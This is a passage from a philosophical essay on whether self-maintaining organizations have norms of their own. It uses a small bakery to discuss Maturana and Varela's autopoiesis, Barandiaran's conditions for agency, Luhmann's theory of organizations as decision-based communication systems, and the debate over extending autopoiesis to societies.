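# Do Organizations That Must Maintain Themselves Have Norms of Their Own? Luhmann's Social Systems, Revenue-Dependent Firms and AI Collectives

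## What it means for a system to maintain itself and to have norms of its own

When a bakery company nears bankruptcy, things are going badly for its owner, employees and creditors. It is harder to say whether anything is going badly for the company itself. On one view, a company is a tool that people set up to get something they want, and it succeeds or fails only by their standards. On another view, a company resembles a living thing, because it lasts only as long as it can draw what it needs from outside and replace parts that wear out or leave. Things can go badly for an animal even if nobody wants anything from it, and some theorists think the same is true of an organization.

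Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from biology. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "produce", for the form of organization they thought all living things share. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann later applied the word to social systems, including organizations, and Maturana and Varela both objected. Philosophers of biology and cognitive science have used related ideas to work out what makes something an agent, whether it is a bacterium, a person, a government or an AI system.

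Suppose a small bakery company with one owner and twelve employees is losing money and will be unable to pay wages in a few months. It will close, but no one involved will be harmed: the owner was ready to retire, a competitor has offered all the employees better-paid jobs, and the creditors will get their money back. Anyone who thinks that something has still gone wrong has to say for whom. To do that, they need to explain how a system can maintain itself, and when a standard of success belongs to the system and not merely to people with an interest in it.

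### Self-production in a cell

Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components. Through their interactions, these components must keep regenerating the network that produced them, and they must also set it apart as a unit in the space in which they exist. The system's materials may change, but the pattern of relations among its processes, which Maturana and Varela call its organization, stays constant.

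The standard example of a system that maintains itself is a living cell. Metabolism, the cell's web of chemical reactions, turns nutrients into proteins, fats and nucleic acids. Some of the proteins are enzymes, which speed up the reactions that make further components. Other products form the membrane around the cell, which keeps the molecules close enough together to go on reacting. In a 2002 interview with Pörksen, *Autopoietische Maschinen und die Organisation des Lebendigen*, Maturana says that without the membrane the molecules would drift apart into a broth, and no distinct entity would remain. He traces the idea to 1963, when he sketched a circle on the blackboard in a friend's laboratory to show that DNA and proteins each take part in making the other.

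Xabier Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) reduces the loop to three reactions in a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell: A → B + W, B → C + M, and C + F → 2A. F is food from outside, W is waste and M is a membrane molecule. Each round turns one molecule of A into two, using one unit of food and adding a piece of membrane. The loop runs down if the food stops, and if the membrane is lost, A, B and C disperse and no longer come into contact.

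A car factory also runs a dense network of processes, but it produces cars, which do not rebuild the assembly line, and its robots and conveyor belts came from other manufacturers. Maturana and Varela call such a system allopoietic, meaning that its operation produces something other than itself. Their example is the car, whose parts are made by processes separate from the car's own operation. They also hold that crystals do not produce themselves. A crystal has a definite organization, the lattice in which its atoms sit, but it is static, and nothing in it produces anything.

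The factory is a clear case only if we consider the plant alone. The company that owns the plant hires and trains people, orders replacements for worn-out robots, and pays for all of this by selling cars. Organization theorists disagree about whether that company is more like its factory or more like a cell.

A system can be useful to somebody else and still maintain itself. Maturana and Varela allow that an observer can treat an autopoietic system as part of a larger arrangement, with inputs and outputs, and that this leaves the system's own organization unchanged. For example, a baker supplies yeast with sugar to get the gas that makes bread rise, while the yeast cells go on producing themselves. By the same reasoning, if a company earns money for its owner, that does not prove it is only a device for earning money.

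### Whose failure it is

Maturana first tried to distinguish living things in terms of purpose. In the interview, he recalls describing them as systems that have no purpose outside themselves, so that whatever they do has its significance within their own existence. He contrasted them with systems whose purpose lies elsewhere, such as a car, which can't be defined without mentioning that it is for getting people from one place to another. He gave up this description because "reference" describes a relation between things, and he wanted to describe the processes inside the system that produce its self-reference.

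In his book with Varela, Maturana went further. They argue that purposes and functions belong to an observer's description and play no part in how any machine works, living or not, and they conclude that living systems are "purposeless systems". On this view, a biologist who says that a bacterium swims in order to feed is placing the bacterium in a wider context and summarizing what tends to happen there. So autopoiesis, as they first defined it, does not imply norms. Varela later changed his mind, and in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber he defended natural purposes in organisms. Most writers who now attribute norms to living things follow his later view.

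A thermostat's standard of success is a designer-derived norm, which means it holds only because a maker, owner or user wants something from the system. If the owner of a house sets the thermostat to 20 degrees and the room drops to 15, the thermostat has failed for the people in the room, who are cold. Nothing in its casing or circuitry depends on the room being warm. If the owner then turns the dial down to 15, the same device in the same cold room is succeeding.

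If a bacterium swimming up a gradient of sugar turns the wrong way and runs out of nutrients, its metabolism stops and it dies. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) uses this case to show how good and bad can follow from the way a system is constituted. Some compounds are nutrients that the bacterium needs to maintain itself, while others are poisons that degrade its membrane or its metabolic network. This is true whether or not anyone wants the bacterium to live, and nobody could make the poison nourishing by changing a setting. A standard of this sort is an intrinsic norm, one that holds for a system because of how the system itself exists and works.

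Such norms can be specific. In Barandiaran's protocell, B has to yield membrane molecules fast enough to replace the ones that decay. The membrane has to let food in slowly enough that the protocell does not burst, but fast enough that the loop of reactions does not run down. The protocell can fail to meet any of these rates, and failing has consequences for the protocell itself.

A system's outward behaviour doesn't reliably show which kind of norm governs it. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, although the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. Self-regulation isn't a reliable guide either. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) calls a thermostat's control of a room "extrinsic" and an organism's control of its body temperature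 "intrinsic", but those labels describe what the system regulates. A laptop whose fan cools its own processor would count as intrinsic, even though engineers chose the temperature limit to keep the laptop useful to its buyer.

A system can learn without setting its own norms. A robot can acquire new associations, but according to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), the designer still decides what the robot should find relevant about its surroundings. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise distinguishes how sophisticated a system's feedback is from where its criteria come from. A controller that tracks its distance from a target and a program that learns from delayed rewards both adjust what they do, but someone else may have set the standard for success in both cases.

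Organizations raise a further complication because they are made of people. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) points out that the natural materials of an artefact keep their own ends: a bed is for sleeping on because its maker and users say so, while the wood in it goes on behaving as wood. People have much richer ends than wood does. When the bakery struggles, thirteen people have plans and worries about it. These are distinct from any stake the company itself has in the outcome, and listing them does not settle whether it has one.

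### Three conditions for agency

The most widely used test in this literature requires more than intrinsic norms. It comes from *Defining Agency* (2009), in which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde surveyed definitions of "agent" from robotics, AI and biology. They found that the definitions share the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they drew three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for agency.

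Individuality requires that a system distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity. A bacterium meets this condition because it continually makes its own membrane. A gas in a container does not, because only the container holds it together. A "workplace" made up of a table, a pen, paper, a computer and a lamp also fails to meet it, because the objects form one thing only when someone finds it convenient to group them. The argument for this condition is that identity cannot always depend on an observer. The observer would need an identity too, and if that came from another observer, the explanation would never end. Some things must therefore have an identity that is, in a phrase from the philosopher Hans Jonas, "owned by, not loaned to" them.

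Interactional asymmetry requires that the system be an active source of its interactions with the environment. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets this condition. A kitten whose mother pulls it close to warm it does not, because the mother is doing the work, even though warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own standards. Barandiaran and colleagues found problems with two ways of defining the condition. Who supplies the energy is not a reliable test, because a gliding bird is acting even while the wind carries it. Statistical measures of influence may not distinguish a person diving off a cliff from a person falling off it, because both go through nearly the same physics.

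Their solution is to look at the terms of the interaction. Let S be the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. Each changes in a way that depends on both, so dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E), under a set of conditions Q. Agent and environment are symmetrical in these two equations. The asymmetry comes from a third, Δp = H(S), where p is some of the conditions in Q and the change holds only for a limited time. The diver's muscles alter p, from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls the diver down. An agent is a system that makes such alterations repeatedly and systematically. They concede as a weakness that the modeller is often free to choose what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable.

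They also require that the alteration come from the system as a whole, which matters for companies. A subsystem that regulates everything else by a fixed norm, regardless of the system's current state, counts as an outside constraint on the system. A bakery whose owner makes every decision by their own rule would have trouble meeting this requirement.

Normativity requires that a system regulate its interactions according to a norm that it generates itself. The bacterium meets this condition too, since its swimming helps maintain its own metabolism. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease does not. The person is an individual and the movement comes from within, but it isn't regulated by any norm of the person's, which is why nobody calls it an action. Planets don't meet the condition either, because they cannot break the laws of motion, and there can be no norm where failure is impossible.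 Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly exclude standards imposed from outside, as when a system optimizes a function that somebody else has fixed.

López-Díaz and Gershenson find this account too permissive. They group it with older theories that equate agency with robust self-stabilization, and they reserve "agency" for systems that adjust their behaviour in anticipation of possible futures. Their objection about self-stabilization doesn't seem to apply, since the 2009 definition already excludes anything whose norm comes from a user or an observer. Their requirement of anticipation, however, does go beyond that definition.

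Barandiaran and colleagues combine the three conditions in a definition that refers only to processes, not to life. A system consists of a network in which every process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down in isolation. The network also depends on its environment for certain things. The system is an agent if it alters its coupling with that environment in ways that help to keep some of its own processes going. The processes they list include chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity and social habits. Agency therefore doesn't require life, though being alive is enough for it, at least where a living thing has to regulate its dealings with its surroundings.

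They left collective agency for later work. Barandiaran's 2025 paper goes a little further. It names human organizations, along with organisms and ecosystems, as paradigm cases of self-sustaining wholes, ascribes agency to individuals "or individualized collectives", and mentions governments among the things that really have agency. But its worked example is a protocell, so the claim about organizations remains an assertion.

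### Three questions about the bakery

People who discuss whether a company is "like an organism" tend to treat three questions as one: whether it is a unit, whether it produces itself, and whether anything is good or bad for it. The answers can differ, since a crystal is a unit but does not produce itself. Maturana and Varela originally described the cell as a unit that produces itself but has no purposes.

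The bakery's name, bank account and entry in a register don't settle whether it is a unit, because a registrar and a bank gave it those. In Jonas's terms, they are an identity on loan. A critic could say that the company, like the desk and lamp, is a grouping that people find useful. To answer the critic, one would have to show that something in the company's own running determines what belongs to it, such as which people work there and which debts are its own.

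Self-production, or autopoiesis, is a stricter requirement. The bakery recruits and trains its employees, but it does not make human beings, and Bich and Arnellos (2012) argue in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology* that autopoiesis is possible only where components transform and decay as molecules do. One could reply that a company's components are not people, or that a network can sustain itself without producing its components. The second reply is roughly why Varela came to separate autonomy from autopoiesis.

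Those who derive norms of good and bad from self-maintenance appeal to precariousness, meaning that the system will fall apart unless it keeps doing the right things. Yet a tornado also sustains its own pattern for a while and disappears when the weather changes, and few people would say that the change was bad for the tornado. Barandiaran doesn't count a tornado as an agent because there is nothing it can do to survive. The bakery seems better placed, since it can raise its prices, drop the cakes that lose money or move to a cheaper street. But it does these things only through its owner and employees, who may be acting entirely in their own interests.

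## Luhmann's theory of organizations as systems of communications

The bakery can't be autopoietic if it consists of its owner and employees, since it doesn't make human beings. Yet it seems natural to describe it that way, because it does everything through them. A whole society has the same problem if its elements are people, since biological processes produce them.

In *Social Systems*, published in German in 1984, Luhmann kept the term "autopoiesis" but argued that the elements of a social system are communications and nothing else. Luhmann (1986), in *The Autopoiesis of Social Systems*, applies Maturana's definition strictly, so that a system must produce as a unit everything it uses as a unit, down to its smallest elements. This rules out people as elements, but a remark can qualify because it counts as a question, an order or a refusal only through its connections with other remarks.

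Earlier sociologists often treated actions as the elements of society. But an actor's intentions define an action, so it leads back to the person. Luhmann regards action as a simplification that communication needs. *Unlocking Luhmann* (Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito, 2021), a keyword guide to the theory, explains that participants attribute what they hear to someone so that they know whom to answer and hold responsible.

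People belong to the environment of social systems, though this doesn't make them unimportant. Baraldi and colleagues describe life, consciousness and communication as three separate levels of autopoiesis. Cells come from cells, thoughts lead to thoughts, and communications lead to communications, but nobody can pass a thought directly into another mind or into a company. A baker's unspoken worries about her mother, for example, are not part of the bakery.

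### One exchange in the bakery

Suppose Marta, one of the bakers, tells the owner that the big oven is slow today. Luhmann defines communication as a combination of three selections, each made from several possibilities.

The information is that the oven is slow, selected from other possibilities, such as that the flour is late or that all is well. Luhmann denies that information exists in the world ready to be picked up. The oven has some temperature whether or not anyone speaks, but "slow" is a comparison with what the bakers expect of it. The utterance is Marta's act of saying so. She could have kept quiet, told a colleague or left a note, so others may guess at the reasons for her choice. Understanding is distinguishing what she said from the fact that she said it. Baraldi and colleagues contrast this with a rumbling stomach, which other people can hear but nobody holds responsible for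 saying anything.

The owner can respond to the information, by asking how slow the oven is, or to the utterance, by asking why Marta didn't mention it yesterday. The owner may also misunderstand her and take a technical remark as a complaint about the workload. Luhmann counts misunderstanding as a kind of understanding, since even a mistaken reply treats her words as something she said.

If the owner walks past wearing headphones, Marta has only tried to communicate. Åkerstrøm Andersen (2001), in *The Undecidability of Decision*, reports Luhmann's view that communication is "created backwards". On this view, a remark becomes communication only when someone replies, and the reply also settles what the remark was, for example a joke or a serious warning. Understanding, in this sense, is how a later communication connects to an earlier one, whatever the hearer thinks.

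"Reply" is too narrow if taken literally. Grothe-Hammer (2022), in *The Communicative Constitution of the World*, allows for indirect connections. He recalls that a war novel changed how he talked to people while working behind a bar, though probably no observer could have traced his words to the book. By that standard, if the owner says nothing to Marta but phones a repair firm at nine, the call takes up her remark. This looser standard is more plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an observer often can't tell whether a remark had no effect or had one that left no trace. Grothe-Hammer also says communication requires at least two human beings, but the three selections don't mention humans, so it remains open to argument whether AI systems can participate.

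Communication includes understanding but not acceptance, so the exchange continues just as well whether the owner thanks Marta or insists that the oven is fine. Luhmann even argues that a system designed to produce consensus would soon end, because there would be nothing left to say.

A communication is over as soon as it has happened. Baraldi and colleagues consider this emphasis on momentary events Luhmann's most important change to the biological concept. A cell's proteins last for a while, and the cell replaces them with more of the same, whereas Marta's remark is over at once and something different that connects with it has to follow. Luhmann thinks self-production is easier to recognize in social systems than in cells, because a system whose elements vanish at once constantly needs new ones, and no outside source could supply suitable ones fast enough.

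The bakery may produce no communications between closing time and early morning, but its structure carries over. For Luhmann, this structure consists of expectations, such as who will open up and which dough comes first. These expectations let the first remark of the morning connect with the last one of the evening before.

### How a closed system can depend on its surroundings

Luhmann calls such a system operationally closed, meaning that each of its operations connects only to other operations of the same system. The system still needs things from outside. In his posthumous book *Organization and Decision*, whose second chapter appeared in English as *Organization as an Autopoietic System* (2018), Luhmann gives the example of the brain, which operates only through its own operations but relies on a constant supply of blood. He adds that no causal theory could accept a system other than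 God that held all the causes of its own production.

The bakery likewise could not run without electricity, flour and the bodies and minds of thirteen people. But its operations are communications, and flour enters them only as the subject of an order, an invoice or a complaint. Feelings, too, enter only when someone communicates about them. Marta may hate the night shift for years, but the company cannot respond until she says so or someone remarks on how she slams the trays.

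Luhmann calls a lasting relation of this sort structural coupling. Each side triggers changes in the other without determining what the other does. In a passage that Grothe-Hammer quotes, Luhmann gives the example of someone who reads that butter and tobacco are unhealthy. From then on, they are someone who ought to know this, whether or not they believe it. Similarly, a notice about punctuality on the bakery wall makes each employee someone who has been told, but it doesn't determine who will be on time.

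A critic can fairly object that Marta and the owner do the talking, and that remarks don't make further remarks as enzymes speed up reactions. Maturana and Varela had similar doubts about extending autopoiesis to social systems at all. Luhmann can answer that the owner's thoughts don't determine what a sentence means to its hearers or what happens next in the company. That is a good reason not to reduce a company to the plans in people's heads, but a weaker reason for saying that communications produce one another, since it leaves people as the main causes. In *Organization and Decision*, Luhmann himself grants that autopoiesis has "no empirical explanatory value as concept", and says its main use is to force other concepts to adapt.

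### Decisions that lead to further decisions

For Luhmann, a family dinner and a company both consist of communications, but the communications that matter in a company are decisions. He treats a decision as a communication that also conveys a rejected alternative, whereas most people think of it as a mental event that the person then announces. In an example that Grothe-Hammer takes from the organization theorist David Seidl, saying "I love you" conveys only that message, while a decision to employ candidate A also conveys that the company could have employed candidate B.

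This leaves decisions open to attack, since everybody can see candidate B. Guests at a dinner can ignore a decision to play charades, but in an organization, ignoring a decision can itself count as a decision once somebody makes an issue of it. Luhmann extends this to operating a machine and to coming late to work. If Marta arrives at five instead of four, she is merely late unless someone, such as the owner, objects. The objection makes her lateness a decision to disregard the rota, and someone then has to decide what to do about it.

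The breadth of this idea is also its weakness. If people can turn any behaviour into a decision by questioning it afterwards, then the claim that organizations consist of decisions risks being true by definition. It has more content when it concerns how decisions build on one another. Luhmann took from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon the idea of a decision premise, which is something that later decisions take as given. He distinguishes three kinds that an organization can decide on:

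- **Programs** are rules and goals, such as throwing out bread after one day or selling fifty more loaves a day by summer.
- **Communication channels** determine who reports to whom and who may give orders to whom.
- **Personnel** premises concern which people hold which posts. They matter because two people with the same instructions will often decide differently.

Other premises arise without anyone deciding on them, and Luhmann calls these the organization's culture. A bakery can order its staff to be polite to each other, but it can't order them to like each other, and whether they do will affect many later decisions. Explicit rules also need interpretation. Grothe-Hammer gives the example of a rule that the shower must be cleaned after every use, which leaves open what counts as "use" and "cleaned". People settle this again each time they apply the rule, and may change the rule slightly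 in doing so.

Suppose one of the bakery's twelve employees has just left. The company might then make these decisions:

1. It fills the vacancy with Ines, a pastry cook, and turns down an experienced bread baker.
2. It decides to sell wedding cakes, since it now has someone who can make them.
3. It requires customers to order cakes two weeks ahead and to pay half in advance.
4. It sends cake orders straight to Ines and not through the shop manager.
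5. Ines turns down a couple who want a cake in nine days.
6. The couple complain, and the owner gives them their cake and cuts the notice period to one week.

Hiring Ines supplied a personnel premise for later decisions. The plan to sell wedding cakes and the notice period are programs, and sending orders to Ines opens a communication channel. Her refusal relied on all of these, which gave her the authority and a ground to refuse. The owner's response then changed the rule she had applied, so the bakery will apply a different rule to the next couple.

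Nobody planned this sequence. Luhmann contrasts his view with theories of action, which link one act to the next through the actor's purposes. On his view, a decision leaves open more continuations than anyone foresaw, and the next decision selects one of them, usually in light of what has already happened. Later decisions also leave out much of the information behind earlier ones. The evidence about Ines may have been mixed, with a splendid trial cake and a lukewarm reference, but the plan to sell wedding cakes starts from the fact that the bakery has a pastry cook. Luhmann calls this uncertainty absorption, a term he took from Simon and James March.

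If Ines leaves after a year, the bakery will probably advertise for another pastry cook, because cakes are on the price list and customers have booked them, so her post will outlast her time there. Luhmann can therefore answer the critic who thinks a company is only a convenient grouping, like the desk and the lamp. According to *Organization and Decision*, the decisive question is whether an organization draws the line between itself and its surroundings or someone else draws it. Ines's membership in the bakery began with a decision and will end with another. A bill for almond paste is the bakery's because someone authorized by earlier decisions placed the order.

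The answer is incomplete, because people outside the bakery also help decide where its boundary lies. A court can rule that a dismissed employee still works there. Luhmann could reply that the ruling belongs to the legal system, and that the bakery still has to decide how to respond. That is true, but the bakery is then drawing its boundary under rules it did not make.

### Payments and the firm that cannot pay

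Luhmann analyses the economy in the same way, with payments as its operations. When a customer pays four euros for a loaf, the bakery becomes able to pay someone else, and the customer can no longer spend those four euros. The bakery passes the ability on when it pays the miller, and then has to restore its own by selling more bread. As Baraldi and colleagues explain, each payment produces both an ability and an inability to pay, and this keeps the economy moving. A need such as hunger counts in the economy only when someone weighs it against a price and either pays or doesn't.

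A single event can belong to two systems. Grothe-Hammer points out that an organization's decision to spend money is an operation of both the organization and the economy. If the bakery buys a dough mixer, the payment enables the dealer to make payments of its own. The purchase is also a decision, which leads the bakery to train its staff and perhaps to stop kneading bread by hand.

Suppose the bakery can no longer pay. In Luhmann's account, this barely affects the economy, because customers buy from another baker and payments continue. Inability to pay is also common, since everyone who spends money becomes slightly less able to pay. But the insolvent bakery can't restore its ability to pay. It needs to sell bread to buy flour, and it can't make bread without flour.

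The organization may go on for some time after that, because by Luhmann's definition it lasts as long as one decision leads to another. An insolvent bakery still has to decide such things as which employees to dismiss first, whether to contest a claim and what price to accept for the ovens, and these decisions could continue for months after it stops baking. A village choir with no money can go on for decades deciding what to sing. A firm's decisions depend on money, as the brain depends on blood, but the firm does not consist of money.

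Luhmann therefore starts from a different point than theorists who begin with an organization's need for resources. He writes that his approach shifts the basic problem of systems theory "from maintaining resources to that of maintaining a difference", meaning the difference between system and environment. He also asks what allows someone to observe an organization as an organization, rather than stating what it must have to exist. His theory can describe a bankruptcy in detail, but it gives no special importance to a firm's need to earn enough to survive.

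### Norms as expectations, and autopoiesis as a bare fact

Luhmann's theory of norms distinguishes two kinds of expectation. An expectation is cognitive if people revise it when it isn't met, and normative if they keep it regardless. Suppose the miller promises flour by five and delivers it at seven. The bakery can revise its expectation to seven and start the dough later, or it can keep expecting flour by five, complain and demand a discount. Baraldi and colleagues give science and law as the large-scale examples. A new discovery can be a reason to change a theory, but a theft is no reason to repeal the law against theft.

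The bakery can have norms of this kind, and there is a good case for calling them its own. A rule against selling yesterday's bread as fresh arose from the company's decisions, guides its dealings with customers and still holds when someone breaks it. The rule may have begun as the owner's wish, but it binds new employees who have never heard the owner mention it. In that respect it resembles the self-generated norm that Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent.

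A norm in Luhmann's sense exists only as long as a system holds to it, whereas the norm that makes sugar good for a bacterium applies regardless of what anyone expects. The content of a Luhmannian norm can also be almost anything. The bakery could insist that a plain loaf must never cost more than two euros, even as the price of flour doubles and the bakery goes bankrupt. Nothing in Luhmann's concept would make it a mistake to uphold the norm to that point.

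The bakery could also adopt its own survival as a norm. If the owner and staff have always treated it as settled that the town's bakery must stay open, closing would disappoint one of the company's own expectations. Luhmann's theory also allows for the opposite norm. A bakery set up to feed workers on a two-year building site might hold just as firmly that it should close when the site does, and staying open would then violate its norm. Luhmann writes that when organizations form lasting descriptions of themselves, they opt for certain normative assumptions, and that these mostly remain controversial.

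Autopoiesis doesn't supply a norm by which a system could do better or worse, because Luhmann treats it as all or nothing. A system that stops producing its elements no longer exists, and one that continues can be more or less complex but not more or less autopoietic. Luhmann borrowed a comparison from Maturana, that a woman can't be a little pregnant. Baraldi and colleagues infer that any system that exists is already adapted to its environment, so there is no better or worse adaptation. A thriving bakery and one with three weeks' cash left are both fully autopoietic, and the concept gives no basis for saying that the poorer one is doing worse.

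In the late 1980s the German legal sociologist Gunther Teubner agreed that circularity is either present or absent, but argued that a system's autonomy comes in degrees. Law gains autonomy as it defines its own components, such as what counts as a legal act, and uses those definitions. It becomes autopoietic when its components produce one another. Other legal theorists have doubted that law is autopoietic where corruption or political pressure regularly decides cases, and Marcelo Neves described law in Brazil as allopoietic. Luhmann answered that autopoiesis means only that one operation follows another, whatever the cause. On this view, a judge who takes a bribe still issues a judgment that later judgments can cite.

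Teubner's idea that autonomy comes in degrees suits companies well. A franchise bakery that takes its recipes, prices and suppliers from a head office has less autonomy than an independent one, even though both run on decisions. But the franchise may prosper while the independent bakery fails, and Teubner's scale gives no reason to think that more autonomy is better for a company.

Luhmann's functional analysis treats the continuation of a system's operations as a problem and compares the structures that could solve it. This doesn't supply the missing value, even though people usually call something a problem only if they want it solved. Baraldi and colleagues make clear that an observer makes this comparison, and that talk of function and adaptation also comes from an observer. An epidemiologist can likewise ask which routes of transmission keep a virus going without thinking it good that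 the virus continues. Luhmann allows that a system can observe itself, so the observer may be the bakery. If a staff meeting concludes that the company must be saved, that conclusion is one more communication, and others will follow it. A decision to close would also lead to further decisions until there was nothing left to wind up.

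## Why Maturana and Varela rejected autopoietic societies, and the replies

Maturana and Varela meant to add an appendix on society and ethics to their essay on autopoiesis but never agreed on what it should say. Maturana put his version into the introduction to the 1980 English edition. Varela had published his own views a year earlier in *Principles of Biological Autonomy*. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who co-wrote *Defining Agency*, and Evan Thompson have since reissued Varela's book with more than 220 marginal notes.

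Maturana and Varela both came to deny that societies are autopoietic. Varela thought that a society does not make its own parts. Maturana agreed, and he also thought that a description of a society that omits its people leaves out what makes it social.

### Varela's argument

Varela's first premise is that a network, however well it holds together, is autopoietic only if it produces its own components. Luhmann accepted this, so he had to explain what a social system produces.

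Varela's next premise is that the components must mark the system off from its surroundings in the space where they exist, as a membrane does for a cell. According to Whitaker (1995), in *The Observer*, a newsletter on autopoiesis, Varela called this a topological boundary and thought that some systems, such as animal societies, have none. Luhmann replied by dropping the requirement that the boundary be spatial. Becerra and Giordano (2019), in *Sistemas, sociología y constructivismo en el debate entre Maturana y Luhmann*, explain that he regarded territory as one of the obstacles to a theory of society. In his view, the way communications connect with one another over time sets them apart from everything else.

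Maturana and Varela's own text gives Luhmann some support. In a passage that Becerra and Giordano quote from the Spanish edition, Maturana and Varela write that a system is autopoietic in a given space if components produced in that space make it a unit there, and that it is a living system if the space is physical. The second condition seems to allow for autopoietic systems in a non-physical space, which would not be alive. But Luhmann's reply works better for society as a whole than for a company. He can say that no communication takes place outside society, but the bakery's customers, suppliers and neighbours communicate with one another without the bakery.

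The last premise is that social interactions do not produce components. Varela called it "very farfetched" to describe them as doing so. He also explained that an observer might be misled because a group of living things can keep its organization constant for years and so seem to produce itself, when only its members are producing themselves. The bakery has had twelve employees for a long time, but each of them stays alive by eating and sleeping, which they would do without the bakery.

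John Bednarz, a defender of Luhmann whose 1988 paper Whitaker discusses, thought that this objection confuses two domains, because how human beings reproduce is a matter for biology and has no bearing on how a society preserves its structure. If social processes have to produce social components, the theorist should look for social components, and Luhmann found them in communications. This is a fair answer to the complaint that a bakery doesn't make bakers, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because Luhmann still has to show that communications produce one another.

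Varela's 1981 paper does not take up that question. Whitaker identifies its targets as the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer, who had declared every social institution autopoietic, and a 1976 paper on self-renewing systems by Milan Zeleny and a co-author. Luhmann, whose work on the subject came later, was not a target. In 1989 Varela made a similar complaint about family therapists who treated families as autopoietic.

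Varela did name Luhmann in a 1994 preface, which Sáez Rubilar quotes in *El problema de la autopoiesis y los sistemas históricos*. He listed Luhmann among the writers who had followed Beer, and called extending autopoiesis to societies an abuse of language. He wrote that the abuse occurs when a network of processes turns into "interactions between people" and the cell membrane turns into the "edge" of a human group. Neither phrase describes Luhmann's theory, in which people are not the elements and a group has no spatial edge, so the criticism as worded still fits Beer better.

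Sáez Rubilar adds an argument that does apply to Luhmann. Varela came to hold that thinking depends on having a body that can sense and move, within a wider biological and cultural setting. If so, it makes little sense to treat minds and communications as separate kinds of system that merely disturb each other. This is a serious objection to Luhmann's account of minds, but less clearly one to his account of companies. Someone could agree that Marta's understanding is thoroughly bodily and still say that an order for flour commits the bakery in ways she never had in mind.

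### What the word "autonomous" keeps and gives up

Varela offered a weaker term, "autonomous," for systems that hold themselves together without producing their components. His 1979 definition, which Whitaker (1998) reproduces in *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, requires an autonomous system to have organizational closure. This means that its processes form a network and depend on one another to arise and to be carried out. The processes must also make the system a recognizable unit in the domain where they exist. In *The Creative Circle*, Varela compares this to an Escher picture whose parts specify one another, as a cell's reactions and membrane do.

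Autopoiesis is therefore one case of autonomy in which the processes also make the components. Varela blurred this distinction in 1981 with a definition of autonomy that, as Whitaker points out, almost repeats the older definition of autopoiesis. His 1979 definition of autonomy is clearer because it concerns how processes give rise to one another and does not require them to manufacture anything.

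Four of the bakery's activities show what such a network could look like: ordering flour, baking, selling bread and paying wages. The bakers need flour to bake and will not keep coming without wages. Bread sales pay for both, but the bread has to be baked first. Each activity would soon stop if the others did, although none of them makes a baker or an oven.

If this counts as closure, the bakery is still a unit under the weaker label because of how its activities depend on one another, and it can need things from outside without ceasing to be one. The label does not imply that the bakery produces its own components or has a boundary in space. Nor does it imply that the bakery is the same sort of thing as a cell, so applying conclusions about cells to it requires further argument.

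The loss of autopoiesis matters less for norms than one might expect. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency requires a network of processes that would each run down in isolation, but it does not require the network to produce its own components. An autonomous bakery that was not autopoietic could therefore meet that part of the definition.

But Varela only left open the possibility that companies are autonomous. He also allowed that observers inside an autonomous system may help specify what it is. This suits a company whose owner and staff have views about what belongs to it, but it makes the company's unity depend partly on those views. It is also hard to tell where the network ends. The bakery's money comes from customers, who earn it elsewhere, and its flour comes from a miller who needs bakeries. Someone who traces these dependencies could draw the network around the whole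 town, and Varela's definition alone gives no reason to stop at the bakery.

### Maturana on who does the communicating

According to Whitaker, Maturana was more willing than Varela in the 1970s to consider autopoiesis outside organisms. Maturana later reserved the term for molecular systems. Becerra and Giordano have collected his objections to Luhmann from about twenty years of prefaces, interviews and comments.

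Maturana based his argument about production on the premise that autopoiesis occurs only where elements interact and so produce more elements of the same kind, as molecules do. Luhmann could accept this premise and claim that communications do the same. Maturana denied that they do, arguing that communications lead to further communications only because of living beings, which are not components of Luhmann's systems.

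The phrase "only thanks to" is too weak to support Maturana's argument. The reactions in a cell take place only thanks to sugar that the cell did not make, and Luhmann never supposed that a system contains all its own causes. Maturana needs a reason to treat people as the producers of communications and not merely as one of the conditions for them. An obvious reason is that the owner decides what to reply to Marta and composes the reply, whereas sugar doesn't determine which protein the cell will make next.

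In a 2002 article, the British systems theorist John Mingers questioned whether communications produce communications at all. *System Theory and Empirical Science* (2005) contains a related complaint, that Luhmann says society consists of communications without explaining how they come about. In *Autopoietic Organizations and Social Systems*, Mingers explains that the comparison with living things is tempting because clubs and businesses keep their identity even as their structure changes and their components are replaced.

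The disagreement arises partly because "produce" can mean two things. When a bakery's owner phones the miller to order ten sacks of flour, the call takes place because a person picked up the phone and spoke. It counts as the bakery's order, rather than the owner's private shopping, because of earlier decisions about who may buy what for the company. Luhmann explains well why the call counts as an order, but Maturana wants to know what caused it. In a cell, the same network both creates a component and makes it part of the cell. An enzyme creates a protein, and the protein's place among the other reactions makes it a component of that cell.

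Luhmann could reply that an order is nothing apart from what it counts as, so whatever makes it an order also makes it exist. That is true of its existence as an order, but it doesn't explain why there was a call at nine rather than silence. The commentary *Can inter-human communications be modeled as "autopoietic"?* (2014) makes the more cautious claim that one can model the dynamics of people's expectations as autopoiesis. Such a model might predict very well how one communication follows another without showing whether people or communications produce them.

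### Maturana on what makes a system social

Maturana's other argument concerns the word "social". He thought of language as a way for people to coordinate what they do, possible only where they accept one another as legitimate partners in living together. He called this acceptance love. He refused to call human relations social if they rest on a different emotion, as competition, obedience and war do.

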